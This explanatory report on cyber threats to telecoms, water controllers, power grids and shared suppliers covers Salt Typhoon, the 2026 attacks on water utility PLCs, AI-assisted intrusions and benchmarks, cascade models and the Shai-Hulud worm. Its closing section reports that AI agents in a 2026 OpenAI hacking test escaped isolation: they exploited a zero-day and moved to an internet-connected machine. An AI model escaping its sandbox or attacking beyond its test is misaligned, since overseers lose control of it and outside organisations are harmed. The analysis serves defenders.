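US officials say Salt Typhoon is a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. By December 2024 the White House had confirmed intrusions at nine US telecom companies (Fortune, 2024), including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The intruders collected phone records and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. Later counts are higher. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* lists at least a dozen US telecom firms and several state National Guard networks, and SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of companies.

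A former official told Bloomberg that the group used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and a second one said it did not break in through SS7. CyberScoop reports that it repeatedly exploited identity management software, which controls who may log in to what, and network edge devices, which connect a company's network to the outside. The guidance US agencies issued in December 2024 suggests how weak the defences were. It included advice to keep logs, list all equipment and change default passwords, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024).

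Senator Ron Wyden argues that if CISA had published the 2022 report, Congress could have imposed security standards in time to prevent the intrusions. Broader rules on logins and edge devices might have prevented them, but fixing SS7 alone would not have, because the intruders did not get in through SS7.

Nobody has shown that the intruders are gone. The Washington Times (2025) reported that AT&T said in January 2025 it detected no activity by state hackers, but this is weak evidence because the company had missed the original intrusion. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* criticizes AT&T and Verizon for giving Senator Maria Cantwell no documents to prove that they had fixed the problem. In the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*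 (2025), Senator Warner describes conflicting assessments from intelligence agencies and says he believes the group still has access. The FBI described the threat as ongoing in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *FBI confirms Salt Typhoon still ongoing* (2026). One specialist told CyberScoop that there were too few known traces to search for, so even a careful company can't be confident that its network is clean.

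T-Mobile did better because it detected the intrusion early. Its security staff searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, and then its security chief and three colleagues went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised machine. SC Media reports that the company largely avoided a wider breach. T-Mobile failed to keep a determined attacker out, but monitoring and isolation limited the damage.

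Salt Typhoon spied on these networks but caused no known outage. Some kinds of access used to monitor a network would also help an intruder disrupt it, which is why Briggs worries that anyone inside a telephone network can "potentially get into everything".

### Repair, identity and imitated voices

A failure in communications makes other failures last longer. Crews restoring power after a blackout need to tell each other which lines are safe to switch on, and telephone masts need power once their batteries run down. If power and telephones fail together, repairing each depends on restoring the other. In the formula for wide failures, losing communications raises $p_4$, the probability that a failure outlasts the repair, for every other service.

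People also use telephones to prove identity. Banks and employers send login codes by text, so an attacker who can intercept the text can use a stolen password. Staff confirm unusual requests by phone, relying on the displayed number and the caller's voice. A caller can fake the number on many networks, and AI can now imitate the voice. During an emergency, an operator at a water plant might therefore get a call from someone who seems to be a familiar engineer and asks them to open a valve.

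Hanging up and dialling the engineer's known number protects against a caller who has faked that number, however convincing the voice is. Calling back doesn't work if the attacker can redirect the call, as SS7 may allow, or if the telephone network is down. An agreed code word still works when a call has been redirected, provided nobody has overheard it.

Much like Murphy and Stone, Manheim expects in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* that cheap AI will end the neglect by attackers that has protected many insecure systems. He blames automated scams partly on phone networks that don't verify callers and on the lack of labels on AI output. Technical fixes for phone networks are progressing slowly, but countries are not cooperating, so untrusted networks stay connected to everyone else's. Scams are also profitable at very low success rates. If an AI system makes 100,000 calls and 2% succeed,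 there are 2,000 victims to help.

The documented uses of AI involve only some of these weak points. Manheim dates the first automation of scams by language models to 2024. The FortiGate intruder used AI to get into more than 600 edge devices, the type of equipment that Salt Typhoon also exploited, but AWS did not describe an attack on telephone networks. Kentik and BGPKIT describe no use of AI in the 2026 hijacks, nor does the reporting on Salt Typhoon.

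Other uses are still projections. Manheim expects AI to organise SIM swaps at scale and to run many intrusions at once, faster than people can respond. In a SIM swap, a criminal gets a phone company to move a victim's number to another SIM card. Manheim was unsure whether the models of the time were good enough. The later results on AISI's Zero Energy network make the intrusions more plausible, but they don't show that an AI agent can take over a telephone company. A route hijack may not require that, since breaking into one small hosting company connected to carelessly run networks could be enough.

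## Internet-connected controllers in water and power plants

Many industrial controllers accept instructions from whoever connects to them, as older routing and telephone protocols do. Controllers operate physical equipment, so someone who takes one over can drain a water tower without access to the owner's office network. In the summer of 2026, attackers got into controllers at water utilities across the United States. Entry was easy and the attackers apparently wanted to cause disruption, so these attacks are a good test of whether weak security leads to widespread failure.

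### Why a controller accepts commands from strangers

A programmable logic controller (PLC) reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs in a cycle that repeats many times a second. At a water tower, the program might start a pump when the level falls below two metres and stop it above four. Engineers often write these programs in ladder logic, a notation that looks like a wiring diagram. The program and its settings make up the project file. Operators follow the process on a display that gets its readings from the controller over a network.

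Engineers change a controller's program by connecting to it with the manufacturer's configuration software. Many controllers accept that connection without checking who is making it, because their protocols date from a time when anyone who could connect was probably standing in the plant, and because a forgotten password can be dangerous in an emergency. Many controllers offer password protection, but owners often leave it off. In July 2026, intruders turned on the password protection and locked the owners out.

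Patching doesn't stop an attacker who uses the manufacturer's own software, because controllers are designed to obey it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) points out that the Iranian-affiliated attackers of 2026 needed no exploit. Controllers also have vulnerabilities that patches can fix, but the owner may have to stop the process to install a patch, and a faulty patch could stop it for longer. Manufacturers no longer issue patches for some old models that still run pumps.

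A cellular modem is a cheap way to connect a remote pumping station, so that nobody has to drive out to every fault. If the modem has a public internet address and passes incoming traffic straight to the controller, anyone in the world can reach the controller. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers attacked in July had no firewall or gateway in front of them. Attackers can find exposed controllers through commercial services that scan the whole internet.

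The owner may not know that the modem exists. CISA (2026) warned that vendors and the contractors who build control systems sometimes install modems without documenting them, and that routine scans can miss them. A modem usually gets its IP address from the phone company, so a utility that scans only its own addresses won't find it.

### The attacks of 2026

A group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard had already used this method in a campaign that began in November 2023. The group targeted controllers made by Unitronics and compromised at least 75 devices. It replaced the controllers' programs with malicious ones, some of which were still being found in 2026.

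On 7 April 2026, six US agencies published the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, attackers had been using Rockwell Automation's own programming software, run on rented servers, to connect to Rockwell controllers on the open internet. They copied project files and falsified the data on operators' displays. A few victims suffered disruption and financial loss. The agencies concluded that the attackers intended to disrupt American infrastructure, and that hostilities between Iran and the US and Israel had probably led them to step up their attacks.

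An update on 22 July added Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers to the list of targets. According to the FBI, the attackers had also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning to operators. At one site they loaded a program that kept the process running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits.

A few days later, a wave of cruder attacks began. On 26 and 27 July, attacks hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). The state's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change their water use. Michigan then reported attacks on nine systems, and an official there said all of them were operating safely (AP, 2026, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*).

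By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of two old Rockwell controller models, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. Control-room software connects to each controller at a fixed address, so operators could no longer see or control the equipment. Some utilities reported flooding and others a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation.

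CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026) cautions that this is not a count of successful break-ins or of separate utilities, and that more than one attacker may have been involved. The US government has not publicly blamed anyone for the July wave. The attacks affected at least 12 states, but nobody has confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

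At about the same time, hackers backed by Iran reportedly broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The Telegraph, which first reported the attack on 22 August, wrote that the wider power supply was unaffected. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, notes that the type of plant and the devices involved are still unknown. The shutdown is too poorly documented to show how the attackers caused it. An executive at the security firm Nozomi Networks, an informed outsider, guessed with "medium confidence" that the same attacker was behind the American and British attacks.

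### What AI contributed

The strongest official evidence about AI is in the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), which five agencies issued on 19 August. Unnamed attackers were using AI and public information to write scripts targeting Siemens S7 controllers. The scripts used a free software library to communicate with the controllers. They looked like legitimate monitoring tools but could read and change a controller's memory and program.

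The agencies believe the attackers were probably studying their targets and building tools for later disruption. The advisory describes no outages caused by the scripts. But the attackers read data from controllers and also wrote to them. Writing to a controller can change a setting in a running plant, such as the level at which a pump stops, so even testing a tool on a live controller can cause an accident.

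The AI-generated script in this campaign targeted Siemens models, while the FBI had seen the July pattern only on the two Rockwell models. Sabin wrote that the script was aimed at a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems, which is true of PLCs in general. The same people may have been responsible for both, since the Iranian-affiliated group had also gone after one of the Siemens models. No agency has reported that AI was used in the July disruptions, and the attackers hardly needed it, because anyone with the right software can change the password on an unprotected controller.

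It is reasonable to suspect that AI helped the July attackers prepare, but this is unconfirmed. Attackers once had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before they could do much with it, and several security specialists told Sabin that AI reduces this work.

AI's role is clearer in an earlier intrusion in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used commercial AI models to break into 11 government organisations and a water utility serving the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attacker used Claude and GPT models for scouting, writing tools, attacking passwords and moving through the office networks. The security firm Dragos reports in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* that the AI identified a neighbouring industrial control system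 without being asked about such systems. AI can therefore direct attackers to a water plant's control systems even if they know nothing about water plants and perhaps have no interest in them.

### How well AI models attack industrial systems

Getting into a controller is easier than knowing how to cause serious damage with it. The attacker has to understand the process it controls, such as which valve protects which pipe and which alarm would alert the operators. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published a test of how well AI models can supply this knowledge.

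Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* that Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps needed to reach particular goals. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, compared with 5.2% for the best American one.

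If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model made 252, and chance would move a score of 36.2% by about six points either way. The gap between 36% and 90% is far too large to be chance. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't tell whether the low-scoring ones lacked skill or refused to help. Frenos also sells security testing for industrial systems, so it benefits from alarming results. However, it used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its chief technology officer thinks better software would have raised the scores.

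The test covered only planning, and a plan can still fail in execution. If a plan has seven steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works only $0.8^7 = 21\%$ of the time, unless the attacker can retry. Retrying can be risky in a plant because unexpected traffic can disrupt industrial equipment. But even a failed attack can stop a pump, so these obstacles protect the public less than they might seem to.

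Other tests include carrying out some of the attack. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports on tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI gave seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system and a 32-step attack on a company network. Each doubling of the computing power the models used during the attack improved performance by roughly the same amount, and AISI saw no levelling off. An attacker can therefore get better results by paying for more computing power, without becoming more skilled. The newest of these models is already ten months old.

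Together, these results suggest that process knowledge will not remain a strong barrier for long, but they do not show that a model can take over a working water plant and damage it on demand.

### Why the damage stayed local

Weak security explains how the attackers got in. The attackers' actions would have failed if the owner had put a gateway in front of the controller or, in many cases, if someone had set a password. Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program when set to "run". These measures were all available beforehand, and the 2023 attacks had shown why they mattered. The US government had tried to require basic precautions at water utilities but had withdrawn the rule.

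The attacks targeted more than 100 systems but did not cause a national water crisis. The damage was limited mostly because of how water systems work and how their staff responded, and some of these protections would be much weaker in a large simultaneous campaign.

Staff at many plants switched to manual operation, opening valves and starting pumps by hand. They noticed the problem quickly because the attackers had locked them out. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits them with isolating the affected systems before there was a major risk to public health. An attack like the one in the 22 July update, which silenced alarms and kept the process running, would give them much less warning.

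Manual operation also exhausts staff. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey was not limited to water utilities, and a small waterworks may be easier to run by hand than a chemical plant. Still, two days is not long if many sites need help at once. For example, a contractor that can restore five sites a day would need two days to restore ten sites after an attack, but 20 days to restore 100.

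The separation between utilities was probably the strongest protection in July. Most American towns have their own water system, so a failure in one does not usually interrupt the supply in the next. John Gallagher of the security firm Viakoo argues in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* that successful attacks on small utilities therefore don't become a broad threat to the public. He is right that failures don't spread between utilities and that most utilities don't depend on each other, but his argument is less convincing when many utilities share the same weakness. The FBI found that several victims had similar network setups provided by third parties, which could let an attacker repeat one success at many sites.

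Suppose 50 utilities each have a 10% chance of losing control in an attack campaign. If the failures are independent, about five utilities fail on average, and more than 12 almost never do. If all 50 use the same contractor's setup, they might instead have a 10% chance of all failing together. The average is still five, but the state may have 50 emergencies on the same day.

Spare capacity gives a power grid a different kind of protection. When the British plant stopped, other plants could make up for the lost output. This would fail if attackers stopped so many plants at once that the lost output exceeded the spare capacity.

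Safety devices may have prevented some damage, although there is little public evidence about their role in July. If a controller's program contains the safety limits, an attacker who rewrites the program can remove them, as happened at the site in the FBI's update. Large plants often use separate safety controllers, but the NSA lists Siemens safety controllers among the models under attack. A mechanical relief valve or a float switch wired directly to a pump has no program to change, so it would work as well in an attack on many plants at once as in an attack on one.

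The attackers may also have held back. Changing a controller's password is easy to notice and mostly reversible, and they could have tried to damage pumps instead. They may not have wanted to, or they may not have known how, and AI would remove only the second obstacle.

### Whether attackers want a general collapse

Like Kevin Mandia, the computer scientist Peter Bentley doubts that many attackers want to bring down everything. In Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse*, he calls crashing the internet "not very useful" and says he expects targeted attacks for money. A criminal needs working banks to get paid. States have other goals, but a small disruption, such as a boil-water notice in a few towns, may be enough for them as well. David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd told Food Manufacturing that many of these attacks begin as a way to embarrass the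 US.

The July attacks fit this view, which is a good reason to doubt predictions of a sudden, deliberate collapse. It is a weaker reason to expect that damage will stay small, because an attack can go further than intended, as the Colonial Pipeline attack did. The FBI found that the effects in July depended partly on whether the controller only monitored equipment or also ran it. The same password change could therefore leave an operator unable to monitor equipment in one town and cause a flood in another. An attacker who hits 100 controllers for publicity may not know which result to expect at each.

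Motives can also change quickly. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign that reached the utility in Littleton, is an example of pre-positioning, in which a state gains access in peacetime for use in a conflict. Other states appear to be making similar preparations. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*, which summarises an annual review by Dragos, reports that several state-aligned groups began mapping control systems in 2025. They collected configuration and alarm files, which can help them interfere with a physical process but are of little use for ordinary spying.

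A state that refrains from attacking 200 utilities does so for the same reason at all of them, such as fear of retaliation. If a war removes that reason, all 200 lose its protection at once. Restraint is therefore least reliable against simultaneous attacks, which would do the most harm.

The risk also grows with the number of capable groups. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says Dragos tracks 26 groups that threaten industrial systems. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of deciding to cause as much damage as it can, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tries in a given year is $1 - 0.99^{26} \approx 23\%$. If AI gives the same ability to 200 groups, the chance rises to 87%. The 1% is invented, and a group that tries may well fail, but the calculation shows that an attempt can be likely even if most groups have no interest in a general collapse.

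## How one failure stops the services that depend on it

A failure at one town's waterworks rarely interrupts the supply in the next town, but both waterworks need electricity for their pumps, and their staff use the same few telephone companies. If one of those shared services stops, waterworks that were never attacked can stop too. In the formula for wide failures, $p_3$ is the probability that an intrusion hits something others rely on. The damage depends on who relies on it and how long they can manage without it.

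### Four types of dependence

Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, sorted the links between infrastructures into four types, including physical, cyber and geographic dependence. A dependence is physical if one system needs the material output of another, as a water pump needs electricity. It is cyber if a system needs information that arrives over a network. When the Galaxy 4 satellite failed in 1998, for example, most American pagers went silent and hospitals had trouble reaching their doctors. A dependence is geographic if one local event, such as a fire in a tunnel that carries power lines and telephone cables, can damage both systems.

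All remaining links are logical, and most of these involve human decisions. In California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001, a cap on retail prices left utilities unable to pay for expensive wholesale electricity, which contributed to blackouts even though the grid was largely intact.

A generator can make up for the loss of a physical link such as grid power, and staff who can run a plant by hand can make up for the loss of a cyber link. Logical dependence is harder to plan for because it has no component to duplicate. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University notes that most analyses concentrate on physical and cyber links.

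### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Nearly 60 million people lost electricity, some for about 17 hours. Spain's grid operator ruled out a cyberattack the next day. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blamed a combination of faults, above all poor control of voltage in Spain. Excessive voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further and made more generators disconnect. The fault reached Portugal in less than 90 seconds, according to the Portuguese Government (2026).

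UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that Spain did not require its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, although they could have done so. The grid operator had already noticed this weakness and was waiting for the regulator to approve a new rule.

Home telephones and internet connections failed first. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* points out that fibre equipment needs mains power in the house, whereas an old copper line often carried enough current to run a simple telephone. People switched to their mobiles, so traffic surged just as the masts switched to battery power. Batteries at Portuguese masts last two to eight hours, and only the most important masts have generators. Operators made the batteries last longer by switching off 5G, which uses a lot of power.

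Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signal data from people's phones to track the loss of mobile service in Portugal during the blackout. Within two hours more than 10% of users had no service, and by the evening more than a third had none. MEO, an operator with large batteries at many sites, had 16% of its customers without service at its worst point. The figure was nearly 30% for NOS, almost 70% for Vodafone and more than 90% for DIGI. DIGI's network was new and concentrated in cities, where rooftops have little room for batteries. Its outage lasted more than a day, which suggests that its central systems failed too. Most of the difference between MEO and DIGI came from preparations made before the blackout.

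Portugal's telecoms regulator found that people could still reach the emergency number wherever at least one mobile network survived, but had great difficulty on fixed lines, according to Lusa's *Anacom calls for better public warning in future blackouts* (2025). The emergency services' own radio network has about two dozen mobile generators for its 550 base stations, and it struggled to keep up as the batteries ran out. Public FM radio had no apparent failures. One national station needs only about 40 transmitters, so it can afford generators at the main ones, whereas a mobile operator may have 5,000 sites to protect.

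Generators then ran short of fuel. *Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) relays an account from ESpanix, a Spanish internet exchange. Petrol stations could not pump without electricity, and tanker trucks got stuck in jams because the traffic lights were out. Staff at a small data centre in Madrid took fuel from their own cars to keep its only generator running, and had 20 minutes' worth left when the power returned. A public water company got its fuel only because the police escorted the tanker. ESpanix had an emergency satellite phone, but it was useless because everyone ESpanix might have called was offline.

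Sources disagree about the water supply. Beck Peccoz lists it among the services that never stopped, while Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) says urban and rural utilities reported interruptions and low pressure. Both are probably right about different places, since only a town below its reservoir can manage without pumps for a while. The National Academies' *Strategies for Reducing the Harmful Consequences from Loss of Grid Power* warns that some large pumps have no generators, so tanks can run down after a few hours. Sewage plants can often store several days' inflow, but the pumps that lift sewage to them frequently have no backup.

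Euronews (2025) reported that hospitals kept their emergency departments open on generators and did only the most urgent work. Patients at home had less protection. The battery in a portable oxygen machine lasts two to eight hours, and at least one person died when a home ventilator lost power.

A longer blackout would have put more strain on the generators. The National Academies cite figures for nuclear plants, where 1% of diesel generators fail to start and 15% fail after running for 24 hours. Hospital generators fail to start ten times as often. If they ran as reliably as the nuclear ones once started, the share still working after a day would be

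$$0.90 \times 0.85 \approx 77\%$$

so nearly a quarter of hospitals with a single generator would be dark. A second generator helps a great deal if it fails independently, and much less if it uses the same empty fuel tank. Mondragon University's *Impact of the blackout on the Basque business community* raises the same concern about fuel, because the hospitals' generators relied on deliveries at a time when few petrol stations were working.

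### What is unknown about longer outages

The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, studied a much worse case in 2018 in *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. By Skinner's account, it found that a hospital might be unable to function even after its power came back if the water and sewage systems were still down. It also found that too little was known about how sectors depend on each other, or how long each could operate without electricity. A state that doesn't know whether its telephones or its waterworks will fail first cannot decide where to send its first generators. The Iberian blackout has since shown some of these dependencies and operating times, but only for the first day of an outage.

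Cost figures have the same limit. In survey results the National Academies report, a typical medium or large business loses about $18,000 from a one-hour outage and $165,000 from a 16-hour one, so the loss per hour falls as the outage goes on. But the results mostly cover ordinary local outages, during which phones work and trucks can deliver fuel, so they are a poor guide to what happens when every backup in a region runs out. The Academies found almost no systematic research on the cost of longer outages.

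In *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies*, written for the German parliament, Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) examined the effects of a blackout lasting at least two weeks across several German states. They expected most telephone and internet communication to fail very quickly, and the federal government's own networks to last two or three days. They concluded that preventing a collapse of society would be nearly impossible.

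That is a judgement about a scenario nobody has observed. In 1998 the centre of Auckland lost nearly all its power for five weeks after its four main cables failed in rapid succession. New Zealand did not collapse, but the area was small and help could come from a few streets away. A blackout's size matters as well as its duration, because a large one also disables the neighbours who would have sent help.

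### When two networks depend on each other

In Iberia, the damage mostly spread one way, from power to everything else. But power stations also need communications, so in principle a failure can pass back and forth between the two networks and grow each time. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues worked out when this destroys both networks.

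Consider first a single network whose links are random, with $k$ links per node on average. Some nodes fail at random and a share $p$ survives. The model counts a node as working only if it is still connected to the network's large central cluster, called the core. Let $S$ be the share of all nodes that still work. An average node has $kS$ links to working nodes, and because the links are random, the chance that it has at least one is $1-e^{-kS}$. A node works if it survived and has such a link, so

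$$S = p\,(1-e^{-kS})$$

When $S$ is small, the right side is close to $pkS$, so a core can exist only if $pk$ is greater than 1. That requires more than $1/k$ of the nodes to survive. The reasoning is the same as for the spread number, with surviving neighbours in place of new infections. As $p$ falls towards $1/k$, the core shrinks gradually to nothing.

Now suppose there are two such networks, and each power station depends on one communications node and vice versa. A pair works only if both of its members are linked to the core of their own network, so the second factor appears twice:

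$$S = p\,(1-e^{-kS})^2$$

When $S$ is small, the right side is now close to $pk^2S^2$, which is smaller than $S$. A small core therefore can't sustain itself and the networks cannot shrink gradually to nothing. They hold together down to

$$p_c \approx \frac{2.4554}{k}$$

and then lose everything at once. At that point $1.2564/k$ of the nodes were still working.

With four links per node, a single network holds together as long as more than 25% of its nodes survive the initial failure. The coupled pair needs about 61%. When the surviving share drops just below that threshold, the portion still working at the end falls from 31% to zero. If 35% of the nodes fail at the start, 46% are still working once the failures stop spreading, but if 45% fail, none are.

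In that last case, the initial failure leaves 55% of the power stations, but some of them are cut off from the main grid, so only 46% still work. The communications nodes that relied on the failed stations then go down, which isolates more of the communications network and leaves 35% of it working. More power stations fail as a result, and the share still working falls to 28%, 21%, 11% and finally zero. A single network with the same initial damage would have stopped at 46%.

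Buldyrev and colleagues also found that, in their model, coupled networks with more uneven connections collapse after fewer failures than those with the same average number of links spread more evenly. A single network with a few highly connected hubs usually withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. In a coupled pair, however, a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one link, and if that link fails, the hub fails too.

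Real infrastructure differs from the model in ways that mostly make it safer. A mast with a battery does not fail when its power station does, and many power stations can run for a while without instructions. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin later found that weaker coupling makes the collapse gradual instead of abrupt, a result listed in the references of *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). A piece of grid that loses its connection to the rest can also keep running if it has generators that match its demand, whereas in the model it fails.

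The model sometimes underestimates the risk of collapse. Electricity flows according to physical laws and can overload a line that is still connected. The Iberian grid collapsed in seconds from a voltage problem, and the communications network played no part. The model also assumes that nodes fail at random, but an attacker can choose which nodes to disable.

The 61% figure therefore shouldn't be used as a safety limit for any actual country. After the Iberian grid failed completely, the main data centres, hospitals and airports kept running, which would be impossible if every node had a strict one-to-one dependence. The finding that still applies to real countries is that backup power and manual control help more than the site that has them, because they weaken the coupling and so make a sudden collapse of the whole system less likely.

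### Suppliers that thousands of organisations share

Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic to core internet infrastructure fell by up to 70% during the blackout but never stopped. Shortly afterwards, a separate power failure inside one large data centre disrupted global routing more than the blackout had. A single building can matter more to the internet than the power supply of two countries if enough networks connect there. Three recent outages, none caused by an attack, showed that the same is true of software companies.

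On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to Falcon, its program for detecting intrusions. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where an error stops the whole computer. The new file called for 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart and could not download the correction, so somebody had to delete the file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. After six days, more than 97% of the Windows computers running Falcon were back online.

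Those 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they belonged largely to airlines, banks, hospitals and other big organisations. An attacker who controlled the same update channel could have erased the disks instead of crashing the machines, and customers with excellent security would have lost as much as careless ones. Some customers had set Falcon to stay one version behind as a precaution, but that setting did not apply to this kind of file. NotPetya is a precedent, because its first victims received it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The attacker still has to break into the supplier, and a large security company should be much harder to break into than a water utility. Such attacks are therefore likely to be rare but very damaging.

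The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began with an error in a single DNS record. Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia run a database service called DynamoDB that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Three copies of an automatic program kept its DNS record up to date. One copy ran late and replaced a new version of the record with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old version as out of date, which left the record with no addresses. The database's servers were still working, but other computers could not find them. Amazon restored the record in under three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours because of the backlog of failed work. Snapchat, Signal and several British banks were among the many services affected.

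Amazon protects against geographic dependence by dividing the region into separate zones, so that a fire or power cut in one does not affect the others. But all the zones used the same DNS record. This implies that an attacker who controlled the naming system could disrupt customers' services without touching their servers, and could keep undoing the repairs. Getting that control would be difficult because it requires deep access to Amazon's internal systems or the help of an employee.

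Cloudflare carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites and filters out attacks on them. On 18 November 2025 its engineers changed the permissions on a database, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors, and the duplicates doubled the file's size. Cloudflare's machines download a fresh copy every few minutes. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit in the program that reads it, so the program crashed, and visitors to sites such as X and ChatGPT got error messages. For a while the system kept recovering and failing again, because only some parts of the database were producing bad files, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal in under six.

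An attacker who could alter that file would have had the same worldwide reach within minutes. An outage at a company that filters traffic also creates a second danger, because sites that bypass the filter to get back online lose its protection. Some site owners did this during the outage by routing visitors around Cloudflare. If someone disabled the filter and then attacked the sites behind it, owners would have to choose between staying offline and being exposed.

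A second supplier is the obvious remedy, but it helps much less if the two suppliers have something in common. Suppose each is down on one day in 1,000. If they fail independently, both are down on one day in a million. Now suppose that one in ten of these failures hits both, perhaps because both use the same DNS service. The chance of losing both is then about

$$0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$$

or one day in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Customers often can't tell which case they are in, because suppliers rarely publish what they themselves depend on. The same arithmetic applies to operators who all rely on one AI model. It may or may not apply to the outages of November 2026, which officials had no evidence to connect.

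### Shai-Hulud, a worm in the software supply

The CrowdStrike, Amazon and Cloudflare outages each started at one company and affected only those who relied on it. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud exploited the same kind of reliance, but it could also copy itself from one victim to the next. It spread through npm, a public library from which programmers download ready-made pieces of JavaScript code called packages. A large program may use hundreds of packages, written by people its developers have never met.

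Installing an infected package ran the worm on the programmer's computer. The worm searched the machine for passwords and access keys and posted them publicly. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to other packages the programmer maintained and released new versions, which spread the worm to anyone who installed them. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks judged, with moderate confidence, that the attacker had used an AI model to write part of the code. They based this on the code's comments and emojis.

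The spread number works here as well, but $v$ is now the share of installers who have a usable publishing key on the same computer. Suppose 1,000 programmers install an infected package before npm removes it, and one in 500 has such a key. Then $R = 1{,}000 \times 0.002 = 2$ and the worm spreads. Programmers with popular packages give the worm many more victims, so a few people account for most of the risk, much like the file server in an office network. Patching does not lower this $v$, but it falls if publishing keys expire quickly or require a second login step.

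A second version appeared in November 2025. It ran before installation finished, and the data it stole turned up in more than 25,000 public code repositories. If it could neither steal keys nor spread, it tried to delete the user's files.

Worms of this kind complicate the advice to update quickly. A programmer who waited a week before installing any new version would probably have avoided both worms, since others would have discovered the infected packages by then. But waiting leaves published flaws unpatched for longer. A reasonable compromise is to install security fixes at once and delay routine updates, though this fails if an attacker labels the infected version a security fix.

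## AI agents as a source and a carrier of failures

Somebody wrote and released Shai-Hulud on purpose. In 2026, AI agents also uploaded malicious code to a public software library and broke into companies, although nobody had intended them to. Most of these accidents happened while AI companies were testing how well their models could hack. Such tests are supposed to run on isolated networks. When the isolation failed, the agents kept attacking, and how far they got depended partly on how secure the outside systems were.

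### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased experimental one, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). The models found a zero-day in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for developers, and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. This is probably the escape that Booz Allen listed.

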